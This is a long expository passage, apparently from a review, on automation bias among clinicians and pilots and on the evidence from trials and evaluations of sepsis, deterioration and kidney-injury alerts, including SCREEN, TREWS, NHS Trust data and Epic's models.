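Professional pilots made similar errors. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of highly computerised aircraft in simulated flights where the automation failed. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes one such test, a flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco with a false engine-fire message. The researchers reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire, but almost all of them shut down the engine anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone wasn't enough evidence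 and that it would be safer not to shut down the engine without more evidence.

Following a fire warning can be reasonable even if it is probably false, but these pilots broke a rule they endorsed, so the shutdown is hard to interpret as a considered choice. In a separate study mentioned in Aviation Today, 75% of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots with paper checklists.

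### Mammograms the software left unmarked

Computer-aided detection software marks areas of a mammogram that may be cancer. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* summarises what appears to be a 2004 experiment on its use by Alberdi and colleagues. A significant number of the specialists failed to act when the software missed an abnormality. When a mammogram was ambiguous, they took the absence of a mark as reassurance that the patient didn't need further examination.

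An independent opinion is most useful when an image is ambiguous, so if the software detects most cancers, the absence of a mark justifies some reassurance. But if the software does poorly on the same images as people do, the absence of a mark is weakest as evidence when a radiologist is in doubt and wants to rely on it.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested wrong suggestions instead of missing ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes their experiment with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. The researchers chose a BI-RADS category, the standard grade for how suspicious a mammogram looks, to suggest for each image, but the radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

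| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap between the columns overstates the harm, because correct suggestions probably raised the scores in the first column above what radiologists would have achieved alone. But it would be surprising if inexperienced radiologists rated only a fifth of mammograms correctly without help, so the wrong suggestions almost certainly did some harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a study of 223 health professionals that did measure unaided performance. Wrong AI advice reduced their diagnostic accuracy well below that baseline.

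Similar errors have affected real patients. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of heart traces in which software had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted a quarter of these diagnoses, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs to control the rhythm or prevent clots.

### Pathologists who saw the software's estimate

Rosbach and colleagues tested 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can give a falsely reassuring result if the sample contains too few tumour cells. Two weeks later, the experts assessed the same images again with an AI estimate on the screen. In each round, they had only 10 seconds each for half of the images.

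The experts worked with real software and the errors it actually made. The software was highly accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on many of the others. With its help, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 points with one.

For their main measure of bias, Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the level required for one form of DNA sequencing. Of the 560 estimates made with AI, 38 (about 7%) were negative consultations, in which people changed a correct first estimate to match wrong advice. In another 29, they changed a wrong first estimate to match correct advice. The software made estimates more accurate on average, but judged by the 25% cutoff, changes that matched its advice were more often harmful than helpful.

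Some of the 38 cases might have happened without the software. Estimates of tumour cells vary a lot, and an expert who first judged a sample to be 27% tumour could easily judge it to be 23% two weeks later. No group repeated the task unaided, so the experiment can't separate this ordinary variation from the AI's influence. The 7% is a share of all estimates made with AI, so the share of the software's errors that experts adopted must be higher.

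Rosbach and colleagues also looked for anchoring, the tendency for a number that someone has seen to pull their own estimate towards it. A standard measure is

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 20%, sees a suggestion of 40% and settles on 30%, the weight of advice is 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the experts' first estimates had a weight of 0.55 and the software's suggestions 0.44.

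A weight near one half can be sensible, because averaging two independent estimates is reasonable when they are about equally accurate. People usually give other people's advice a weight of only about 30%. The experts also moved towards poor suggestions, though less than towards good ones.

The weight of 0.44 is also probably too high as a measure of the AI's influence. Even without seeing the AI's estimates, an expert would tend to give higher second estimates for images that the AI rated higher, because the expert and the AI are responding to the same tumour cells. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of analysis is hard to interpret when the person and the adviser have the same information.

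Negative consultations were no more common under time pressure, with 19 in each condition. The resulting estimates were further from the truth under time pressure (27.8 points against 19.4), but errors varied so much within each condition that this gap could easily be due to chance. There was clearer evidence that experts moved further towards the software's estimate when they had only 10 seconds (average reliance of 0.54 against 0.48, P = .017).

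### Wrong advice from language models

The most direct randomised test of wrong language-model advice took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside other resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

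| | Error-free advice | Errors in 3 of 6 cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages cover all six cases, but both groups received the same advice in three of them. If the errors affected scores only in the other three, the average reasoning score for those cases fell by about 28 points. About 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice may have been larger.

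The trial shows that the quality of the advice mattered a great deal, even though the physicians were trained and free to ignore it. It doesn't show that they would have done better without advice, because nobody worked unaided. In the three altered cases, one group received wrong advice in place of right advice, so the comparison can't separate the harm of the wrong advice from the loss of the right advice.

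*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a larger trial from 2026. It gave 72 physicians with AI training the same kind of test with ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and, for each case, a traffic light showing how three other language models rated the recommendation's accuracy. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9), so at least some of the other group's errors were avoidable. They might have examined doubtful recommendations more carefully, or they might have simply followed the traffic light, which would still be relying on an automated judgement.

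Physicians can also check advice and still accept a wrong answer. Chanda and colleagues asked physicians to judge whether each source CORA cited supported its answer. When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians abandoned their right answer in 15 of 23 cases if they thought at least one source supported CORA, compared with 2 of 25 if they thought none did. Inattention can't easily explain the 15 errors, since these physicians had just assessed the sources.

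CORA's answers were correct 92.9% of the time when most raters thought a source supported them, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. It is therefore sensible for a physician to trust an answer that looks well supported, although some wrong answers look well supported too.

There is less evidence from real consultations. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help with the notes of doctors who didn't. A classifier could barely distinguish the two sets (P = .81), which suggests that the doctors weren't simply copying what the chatbot wrote. The comparison didn't test how doctors responded to wrong advice, so it doesn't contradict the experiments.

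### Why people follow wrong output

Researchers most often name high workload and lack of time as causes of automation bias. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* states that both make it more likely, as do complex tasks and trust in the system. But experiments on time pressure have had mixed results. Rosbach and colleagues cite one in which people depended more on automation when short of time and another in which they depended on it less. In their own experiment, experts under time pressure relied on the AI more but did not adopt more wrong answers.

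One explanation is that people under pressure choose whatever saves effort, which depends on what the software gives them. Accepting a ready-made estimate saves a pathologist work. A triage alert creates work, so the easiest response is to dismiss it, as students in the chemical-plant experiments did when they had a third task and most alarms were false. A busy nurse can also save work by treating the absence of an alert as a reason not to check. If this explanation is right, time pressure should make people follow advice more, neglect alerts more and rely more on the absence of an alert. None of the experiments described here tested all three predictions.

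People defer more when output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. But the students in the flight simulator deferred even with accurate gauges in front of them. Deference may depend just as much on whether people expect a check to reveal an error. The chemical-plant students, for example, checked less when most alarms were true. As a system becomes more accurate, people may therefore become less likely to catch its remaining errors.

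Trust doesn't fully explain why people rely on an aid. The simulator students underrated their aid and still followed it, and the pilots said they required more evidence than they actually waited for. In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, people who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied slightly less on the AI, while those who were more confident when using it relied on it more. The second link could run in either direction, because agreeing with the AI may have made them confident.

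Expertise gives only some protection. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as inexperienced ones but still got most of those mammograms wrong. Among Rosbach and colleagues' experts, reliance on the AI fell by 0.06 for each step up a four-level scale of experience, though only two of the 28 had less than five years' experience. But nearly all the professional pilots shut down the engine. People who work for years with a warning that is nearly always right may learn to act on it at once.

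An experienced clinician who trusts the AI less will adopt fewer of its mistakes but may also reject more of its good advice. Novices have more to gain from an accurate aid, so part of the difference in how much novices and experts rely on it could be reasonable. To show that experience improves judgement, a study has to find that experts reject wrong advice more often than novices do, without also rejecting more correct advice.

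People might also check less because they feel that the computer shares responsibility for the result. In an interview with Aviation Today, Skitka compared this to people making less effort in a group than they would alone. She also suggested that people treat computers as authorities. The clinical experiments by Rosbach, Qazi and Chanda did not vary how accountable participants were, and their mistakes could not harm any patients. In practice, accountability could also encourage people to follow software if they have to justify ignoring a warning but not obeying one. Allegheny County has a rule like this, which requires a supervisor's approval to close a high-scoring case.

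Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, worries about a slower process, in which people lose the skill they need to check the software. If AI takes over the routine examination of bone marrow, pathologists will see fewer ordinary cells and may become worse at recognising the AI's mistakes. Gitau gives no data for this, and showing it would take years of observation. Loss of skill can't explain the flight-simulator results, because the students had only just learned the task and made their errors within about an hour.

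### Can the same person ignore alerts and trust their absence?

A nurse who dismisses alerts may still feel reassured when none appears. In the ward example with a PPV of 14%, the nurse can correctly learn that most alerts are wrong and that the absence of an alert is almost always right (99.5% of the time).

The second is less impressive than it looks, because 98% of all the patients remained stable and a nurse who assumed without any software that each one was fine would also nearly always be right. The nurse also discovers every false alert within minutes, while a patient whom the software failed to flag might deteriorate on someone else's shift. Dismissing alerts and trusting silence both save time, so overload could encourage them together.

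Ignoring alerts and trusting silence can together leave patients worse off than if the hospital had no software. Suppose the nurse would have spotted 12 of the 16 flagged patients and 2 of the 4 unflagged ones without the software, 14 in total. If the nurse ignores every alert, the total stays at 14. If the nurse also stops checking patients without an alert, the total falls to 12, because the nurse now misses the 2 unflagged patients too.

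But people don't always combine the two habits. The students in Dixon and colleagues' study seem to have watched their gauge more closely when they expected false alarms. Their gauge was on the same screen, though, while a ward nurse would have to walk to another bed to check a patient.

Some studies have found both distrust of correct advice and trust in wrong advice within the same group. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians rejected 36% of the correct answers that would have fixed their mistakes and accepted 35% of the wrong answers that contradicted their own. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) reports that physicians trusted some incorrect AI outputs and distrusted some correct ones, but it measured trust through their ratings rather than their decisions about patients. Physicians in both studies responded to advice on the screen, so neither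 study tested what people do when the software gives no warning.

None of the studies described here has observed the same workers both ignoring frequent false alerts and neglecting patients because no alert appeared. The flight-simulator students made omission and commission errors in the same session, but both kinds came from relying too much on an aid that was rarely wrong. The Philadelphia study timed filmed nurses' responses to alarms, which doesn't show whether they also checked less often on children whose monitors were quiet.

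## Do sepsis and deterioration alerts change treatment and survival?

Alerts for sepsis and sudden decline usually lead staff to order more tests and treatments, but only some studies have found better survival. The largest randomised trial, SCREEN, estimated that a simple sepsis alert cut deaths in hospital by 15%, though the reduction appears only after statistical adjustment. A trial of kidney-injury alerts found no overall benefit and a rise in deaths at two hospitals. Better prediction can't fully explain why the results differ, because neither trial used a sophisticated algorithm.

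### Why ward staff miss sepsis and sudden decline

Sepsis is organ damage caused by the body's response to an infection. No single test confirms it, and diagnosis involves considerable subjectivity, as Honeyford, Timney and colleagues (2025) note in *Digital innovation in healthcare*. Its early signs, such as fast breathing, low blood pressure and confusion, also occur in many other illnesses. A patient can also worsen between checks. In the hospitals in SCREEN, staff recorded vital signs every four hours and level of consciousness every twelve.

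Delays in sepsis care seem to affect survival. *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2021), the protocol for SCREEN, cites a study of 5,072 adults with severe sepsis or septic shock. Deaths were more common when staff took longer than 20 minutes to measure lactate, a substance that builds up when tissues lack oxygen. The same was true of delays longer than 50 minutes for blood cultures, 100 for intravenous fluids and 125 for antibiotics. These associations don't show that the delays caused the deaths, because patients whose sepsis is harder to recognise may differ in other ways that affect their survival.

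Warning signs are often in the record long before anyone reacts. In another study that the protocol cites, a median of 11.8 hours passed between patients meeting a simple rule for possible sepsis and a call to the rapid response team, critical-care staff who come to the ward. After the hospital trained staff to recognise sepsis and encouraged nurses to call the team themselves, the median fell to 1.7 hours. Ward staff probably have more room to improve than Copenhagen's dispatchers, who already recognised nine in ten of the cardiac arrests that their software flagged.

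When a sepsis alert fires, a nurse is typically supposed to contact a doctor, who should then examine the patient and decide whether to order a lactate test, cultures, fluids and antibiotics. A deterioration alert only indicates that a patient is likely to die or need intensive care, so someone has to work out why.

### A three-sign rule in 45 Saudi wards

SCREEN took place in five Saudi hospitals between October 2019 and July 2021, and Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues (2024) report its results in *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*. The alert used a rule called qSOFA, which gives a patient one point for each of three signs:

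- a systolic blood pressure of 100 or lower
- at least 22 breaths a minute
- any score below the maximum on the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness

Two points within 12 hours triggered the alert. This rule was far simpler than a machine-learning model and used only measurements that staff had already taken.

When the alert fired, a pop-up prompted the bedside nurse to notify the patient's doctors and document that a physician had received the message. The ward's charge nurse got a sound and a notification on a handheld device. When a physician opened the patient's file, another pop-up prompted them for an assessment and a yes or no answer on whether the patient's condition was consistent with sepsis. Answering "yes" silenced the alert for 24 hours, and answering "no" silenced it for 12. If the physician chose "remind me later", the pop-up reappeared the next time they opened the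 file.

Managers could see how often and how quickly staff on each ward responded. Arabi, Vishwakarma and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial*, describe targets of 15 minutes for nurses and 30 for physicians, which they admit were overambitious. The wards received a report on their performance every two weeks. The researchers also trained staff before switching on each ward's alert, but let the doctors choose the treatment.

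All 45 wards began with the alert in silent mode. Every two months, five more wards started displaying it, in random order (a stepped-wedge design). The analysis included 60,055 patients, 29,442 of them on wards that displayed the alert.

### Did fewer patients die?

The main outcome was death in hospital within 90 days. Critical Care Reviews, a site that summarises trials, reports that 937 of 29,442 patients (3.2%) died with the alert and 961 of 30,613 (3.1%) died without it, so there was no benefit before adjustment. After adjustment, the risk of death was 15% lower on wards with the alert (relative risk 0.85, 95% interval 0.77 to 0.93).

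The two results can differ this much because the groups were in hospital at different times. Most patients without the alert were there in 2019 and early 2020, while most of those with it came later, during the pandemic. Of the patients on wards with the alert, 11.8% had a COVID-19 diagnosis on admission, compared with 5.2% of the others, and 22.7% had a weakened immune system, compared with 15.8%. If sicker patients die at the same rate as healthier ones, something has probably improved their chances, and the adjustment is meant to estimate how much of that improvement came from the alert.

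The trial's estimate was one death averted for every 206 patients screened (95% interval 140 to 425). Among the 29,442 patients on wards with the alert, that would be about 140 fewer deaths, which is a large benefit for a pop-up message. Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality. Well, not really* calls the benefit minuscule and criticises the journal for not discussing whether it matters clinically. The article quotes a crude reduction of 0.1 percentage points, or one death averted per 1,000 patients. The crude figures in fact show slightly higher mortality with the alert, and they are the wrong ones to use here because they ignore the change in patients over time. A reader made this point in a reply and put the adjusted reduction at about 0.5 points.

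A better reason for doubt is that the benefit depends entirely on the adjustment being right. The analysis plan adjusted for the hospital and for whether a ward was treating COVID-19, and treated differences between periods as random variation within wards. The usual way to remove a trend shared by every ward is to include calendar period as a fixed effect, but the plan did not list it as one. If the final analysis followed the plan, a general improvement in care over those two years, such as better treatment for COVID-19, could have made the alert look more effective than it was.

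The rule also flagged fewer patients on wards that displayed the alert (14.6%) than on those that didn't (17.6%), which is odd because the wards with the alert seem to have had sicker patients. Perhaps these patients had less abnormal vital signs and were not as ill as their diagnoses suggest. Or staff may have recorded borderline measurements differently once they knew that a breathing rate of 22 could trigger the alert.

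The trial's choice of outcome is also open to criticism, because it counted anyone discharged alive within 90 days as a survivor and so missed deaths soon after discharge. Sensible Medicine argues for counting deaths wherever they happen. Median stays were slightly shorter with the alert (3.7 days against 3.9), so a few deaths might have happened at home instead of in the hospital. But it is unlikely that all the patients the alert seemed to save died soon after discharge.

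### Were the changes in treatment large enough?

The alert changed what staff did, but less than one might expect from a programme with so much training and monitoring. This table compares patients the rule flagged on wards with and without a visible alert.

| | Alert shown (4,299 patients) | Alert hidden (5,394 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse acknowledged the alert | 73.4% | 12.2% |
| Physician acknowledged the alert | 72.3% | 12.7% |
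| Lactate test within 12 hours | 14.2% | 10.3% |
| Intravenous fluids within 12 hours | 14.4% | 6.8% |
| Blood cultures during the ward stay | 60.3% | 49.9% |
| New antibiotics during the ward stay | 80.8% | 72.2% |

(Some staff acknowledged alerts on wards where they should have been hidden, probably because patients moved between wards. This would tend to make the alert look less effective.)

More than a quarter of nurses and physicians did not acknowledge the alert, even though the system recorded their response and showed it to their managers. Most patients received neither a lactate test nor fluids in the first 12 hours. According to *Electronic sepsis screening and mortality*, a summary of the trial, orders for antibiotics and body-fluid cultures did not rise significantly in that period, probably because many patients were already receiving treatment. A night nurse who replied to Sensible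 Medicine's article similarly wrote that alerts rarely made much difference because the team was usually doing what it would have done anyway.

These changes look too small to explain a 15% fall in deaths. In the hospitals' earlier records, which Arabi and colleagues used to plan the trial, the rule flagged 18.3% of patients. Of these, 8.16% died in hospital, compared with 2% of the other patients, so flagged patients accounted for just under half of all deaths. If the alert helped only the patients it flagged, deaths among them had to fall by about 31%, or 2.6 per 100 flagged patients, to reduce all deaths by 15%. Yet only about 4 more of every 100 flagged patients had a lactate test and 8 more received fluids, and fluids surely don't save one life for every three extra patients who receive them.

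Some of the benefit may have come from actions the table doesn't list. A doctor who came to the bedside might have stopped a harmful drug, treated bleeding or noticed the patient needed closer observation. Communication between nurses and doctors may also have improved. *Electronic sepsis screening and mortality* reports that deaths fell among patients with and without a documented infection, which suggests that the alert, if it worked, improved care in general.

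But a reader replying to Sensible Medicine pointed out that deaths also seem to have fallen among patients the rule never flagged. Training and feedback could have made staff more attentive to everyone on the ward. An improvement over time unrelated to the alert would produce the same pattern, which makes the full 15% harder to accept.

### The harms in SCREEN

| | Alert shown | Alert hidden | Adjusted ratio (95% interval) |
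|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs to raise blood pressure | 2.9% | 2.8% | 0.86 (0.78 to 0.94) |
| New drug-resistant bacteria | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.88 (0.78 to 0.99) |
| Rapid response team call | 4.8% | 4.3% | 0.96 (0.89 to 1.04) |
| Admission to intensive care | 6.0% | 5.1% | 1.03 (0.94 to 1.13) |
| New dialysis or similar treatment | 4.5% | 3.6% | 1.20 (1.11 to 1.31) |
| "Code blue" resuscitation call | 1.0% | 0.6% | 1.24 (1.02 to 1.50) |
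| *Clostridioides difficile* infection | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.30 (1.03 to 1.65) |

(The ratio for blood-pressure drugs is a relative risk. The others are odds ratios, which are nearly the same when an outcome is rare.)

*C. difficile* is a bowel infection that often follows treatment with antibiotics. The protocol for the SCREEN trial cites an earlier study in which antibiotic use and *C. difficile* infections both rose after a sepsis alert was introduced. An increase in infections in SCREEN is therefore plausible, although the adjusted number of days without antibiotics was slightly higher on wards with the alert. The extra dialysis is harder to explain. Patients who survive a severe illness have more time to need dialysis, but the alert could also have led to treatment that harmed some patients' kidneys.

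These comparisons all depend on the same adjustment as the mortality result. The pandemic could just as easily have distorted the mortality result as the dialysis result, so it is hard to dismiss the rise in dialysis as an effect of the pandemic and still believe that the alert saved lives.

### Why a crude rule might still help

SCREEN's rule used only information already in the patient's record, but it required two people to look at that information and respond. If a nurse records fast breathing at noon and a colleague records confusion in the evening, neither may realise that the combination is dangerous. The rule combines the two measurements and gives the nurse a reason to call a doctor, even without being confident about the diagnosis.

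Requiring an answer also addressed several common problems with alerts. If a physician left the task to someone else, the alert came back, and answering it stopped repeats for at least half a day. Copenhagen's dispatchers, by contrast, could ignore their alert without giving a reason.

The rule was also reasonably accurate. Flagged patients were four times as likely to die as the others, and physicians apparently judged that about a third of those flagged had sepsis. Many of the false alerts would still have led staff to someone seriously ill, such as a patient with low blood pressure from internal bleeding, who needs a doctor just as urgently as one with sepsis.

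Every ward that displayed the alert also received the training, targets and reports, so SCREEN cannot show how much of the effect came from the required response. SCREEN also did not compare the rule with a more accurate algorithm that triggered the same response. Such an algorithm might have saved more lives, or saved as many with fewer interruptions.

### Smaller trials of sepsis alerts

Other randomised trials are too small to settle whether sepsis alerts save lives. Ein Alshaeba, Marhoffer and Holleck (2025) pooled seven trials, all published before SCREEN, with 3,409 septic patients in total in *The Effect of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis on Mortality*. The odds of death were 16% lower with an alert, but the 95% interval ran from 40% lower to 18% higher. With alerts, patients received antibiotics only about five minutes sooner on average. The researchers found too little evidence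 to recommend screening, although their pooled estimate is very close to SCREEN's.

Two of the earlier trials in SCREEN's protocol, with 442 and 417 patients, found no benefit from alerts in intensive care. Staff there already watch patients closely, so an alert adds less. A third trial in intensive care compared two alerts, one of which also used machine learning, and found that hospital mortality was 12.4 percentage points lower with that one. An effect that large from a change of algorithm is hard to believe without a larger trial to confirm it.

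Better compliance with guidelines may not save lives either. *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care* (2024) tested a system that paged staff when they were at risk of missing a step in sepsis treatment. Patients received more of the recommended care, but mortality was 8.4% in one group and 8.3% in the other, though the trial was too small to rule out a useful effect. More than two thirds of patients had no positive culture, and doctors stopped antibiotics early in about a third. Many patients may never have had a bacterial infection, in which case treating them faster would not have helped them.

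### TREWS and the patients whose doctors answered promptly

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) is a machine-learning alert for sepsis developed at Johns Hopkins University. *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2022) examined its use in five hospitals over two years. TREWS identified 82% of 9,805 sepsis cases. Clinicians evaluated 89% of its alerts, far more than in most studies of alerts, and confirmed 38% of those they evaluated. When a clinician confirmed an alert within three hours, the median time to the first antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter than for other septic patients.

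Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) analysed deaths among 6,877 septic patients whom TREWS had flagged before anyone started antibiotics (*Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes*). Patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours had a mortality rate 3.3 percentage points lower than the rest (95% interval 1.7 to 5.1) after adjustment for how ill they were, a relative reduction of 18.7%.

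All the patients had an alert, and the comparison is between those whose clinicians responded quickly and those whose clinicians did not. Which patients get a quick response is not random. Suppose an alert has no effect and flags 1,000 septic patients. The infection is obvious in 600 of them, and 10% of those patients die. It is hard to recognise in the other 400, perhaps because they also have heart failure, and 20% of those patients die. Clinicians promptly confirm 80% of the obvious cases and 30% of the others.

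| | Confirmed promptly | Not confirmed promptly |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious cases | 480 | 120 |
| Hard cases | 120 | 280 |
| Deaths | 72 of 600 (12%) | 68 of 400 (17%) |

Patients with a prompt confirmation do five points better, even though the alert helped no one. Adjusting for severity helps only if the record contains what made the case obvious. A blood test can show how ill a patient is, but not that the patient told the nurse about a painful, infected wound. The bias could also work in the other direction if clinicians hurry to the sickest patients or dismiss alerts for people who are barely ill.

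Prompt confirmation may also be a sign of good care in general, since a ward with enough staff will answer alerts sooner and do many other things better. And some clinicians had probably suspected sepsis before the alert appeared, so they might have ordered antibiotics just as quickly without it. The TREWS results therefore support the claim that septic patients do better when clinicians recognise sepsis early, but they don't show how much the alert increased early recognition. Measuring that would require a comparison with similar patients whose alerts were hidden from clinicians.

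### Four NHS Trusts

English hospitals have introduced digital sepsis alerts widely and mostly without randomisation. Honeyford and colleagues treated this as a natural experiment, analysing records from 2010 to early 2020 for about 718,000 patients with infections serious enough to lead to sepsis, in four NHS Trusts (organisations that each run several hospitals). They did not select patients by a recorded diagnosis of sepsis, because alerts lead staff to diagnose milder cases, which lowers the death rate among diagnosed patients even if nobody's treatment improves.

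Every Trust that introduced a screening tool had lower mortality afterwards. But mortality may have been falling anyway, so Honeyford and colleagues projected each Trust's earlier trend forward and compared the projection with actual mortality. They also adjusted for age, other illnesses and the time of admission.

| Trust | What it introduced | Adjusted odds of death within 30 days (95% interval) |
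|---|---|---|
| A | Paper screening tool | 0.93 (0.82 to 1.05) |
| B | Digital alert, locally adapted | 0.96 (0.88 to 1.05) |
| C | Digital alert supplied with the record system | 0.83 (0.75 to 0.91) |
| D | Electronic records, no sepsis tool | 1.27 (1.01 to 1.61) |

Only Trust C had a clear fall. Its alert used blood tests as well as vital signs, but so did the tool that Trust B adapted, which includes lactate. So the algorithms alone don't obviously explain why Trust C improved and Trust B didn't. Trust A used a paper form, and its result is too imprecise to rule out that the form worked about as well as Trust C's software.

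Trust D's rise in deaths after it introduced electronic records may be due to chance or to some other change, but it illustrates how much can change when a hospital installs new software. If a hospital introduces an alert together with a new record system, the disruption might hide the alert's benefit. An alert introduced a year later might seem effective only because the disruption has ended.

In interviews and focus groups with staff for *Digital alerting to improve sepsis detection and patient outcomes in NHS Trusts*, Honeyford, Cooke and colleagues (2026) found that staff made better use of alerts on general wards than in intensive care, and where emergency outreach teams were available day and night. Alerts also worked better when they were unobtrusive and did not compete with several other alert systems. Interviews and focus groups can't show which of these conditions affected survival.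 SCREEN's pop-ups were conspicuous, so a conspicuous alert may do well if staff have few others to deal with.

In two Trusts, the fall in mortality after the alert was larger among older patients. Honeyford and colleagues suggest adapting thresholds and treatment to different groups of patients, but nobody has tested whether this would save more lives.

### Alerts that go straight to the rapid response team

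The Epic Deterioration Index is a score that the American company Epic supplies with its electronic records. An evaluation of it in 11 hospitals, which *NEJM AI* published in 2026, followed a change in who received the alerts. Instead of relying on the ward nurse to notice a high score and decide whether to call for help, the hospitals sent alerts directly to their rapid response teams. (Elsewhere, remote nurses screen such alerts before anyone contacts the ward.)

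The proportion of high-risk patients in the evaluation with a call to the teams rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, and mortality fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. The odds ratio for death was 0.82 with adjustment and would be 0.76 without it, so measured differences between the patients before and after the change explain part of the fall. The adjusted ratio corresponds to a fall of about 3.3 percentage points from the original death rate, rather than 4.5.

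If the alerts caused that fall, there were fewer than four extra team calls for each death averted. The teams might also have arrived earlier for patients they would have seen anyway, so the number of extra calls may understate how much care changed. Still, such a large effect from so few extra calls is a reason to suspect that something else contributed.

Comparing the same hospitals before and after they introduce alerts can't rule out other causes of lower mortality. The hospitals may also have hired more staff, improved other treatments or moved patients to intensive care sooner. If nurses start recording vital signs more or less often, that could also change which patients reach the alert threshold. If more of those patients are only moderately ill, mortality among them will fall even if care hasn't improved.

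The evaluation's comparison with patients just below the alert threshold helps with some of these problems. Those patients did not trigger alerts, but they were nearly as ill and in the same hospitals, so more staff or better treatment should have helped them too. The more their mortality fell, the less of the improvement can be due to the alerts. A fall only among patients above the threshold would be much better evidence that the alerts worked.

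Even this comparison has limits. Patients above the threshold are sicker, so a new treatment for severe illness might help them more. The teams' extra visits could also take time away from patients just below the threshold, and any resulting harm to those patients would widen the gap between the groups. Randomly assigning hospitals or wards would have given stronger evidence, but the result is still notable because the programme changed who has to act, which a more accurate score would not have done.

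### When the model fails

Some alerts can't help much, however well staff respond, because they don't find the patients staff miss. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's original sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. Patients developed sepsis in 7% of the stays. At the threshold they examined, the model flagged 18% of all stays but only 33% of those with sepsis. Patients developed sepsis in 12% of the flagged stays.

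An even smaller share of the septic patients, 183 of 2,552 (7%), were flagged by the model and had not received antibiotics in time. A hospital that followed up every alert would have had to assess 6,971 patients to find those 183, or about 38 for each. Training, pop-ups and rapid response teams could not have raised that 7%, because clinicians had already begun treating the other septic patients or the model had not flagged them.

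Predictions can also look better than they are if the model learns from what doctors have already done. An order for a blood culture is strong evidence that a patient may have sepsis, but a doctor who has just ordered one doesn't need an alert. A validation that counts such late alerts as successes will overstate how much the model could help.

Epic has since released a revised sepsis model, and hospitals have continued to report weak results for its sepsis tools in some patient groups. A 2026 validation in children found a sensitivity of 36% and a positive predictive value of 3%. Staff would have to examine about 33 children flagged by the alert to find one with sepsis, and nearly two thirds of the children with sepsis set off no alert. Changing the alert threshold would reduce one of these problems but worsen the other.

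These results don't justify rejecting every product from the same company. The Deterioration Index predicts death or transfer to intensive care, not sepsis, and a weak predictor of sepsis may still identify patients who need attention. In SCREEN, more than half of deaths occurred among patients the rule did not flag, yet the rule may still have saved lives.

### When a correct alert doesn't help

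An alert for acute kidney injury can hardly be wrong about the diagnosis, because doctors define the condition mainly by a rise in creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. Software can detect that rise as soon as the laboratory enters the result. Poor prediction therefore would not explain a failure of such an alert to improve outcomes.

Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, randomised 6,030 patients with kidney injury in six American hospitals. For half, a pop-up alerted clinicians to the injury and offered a set of relevant orders. Clinicians took somewhat more of the recommended actions when they received the alert, but this had no detectable effect on patients' outcomes. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients with the alert and 20.9% of those without it had worsening kidney injury, needed dialysis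 or died (relative risk 1.02, 95% interval 0.93 to 1.13).

Acute kidney injury has many causes and few specific treatments, so even a doctor who follows an alert perfectly may have little to offer. Clinicians can stop harmful drugs, correct dehydration and look for a blockage, but they have no general treatment comparable to antibiotics for bacterial infections.

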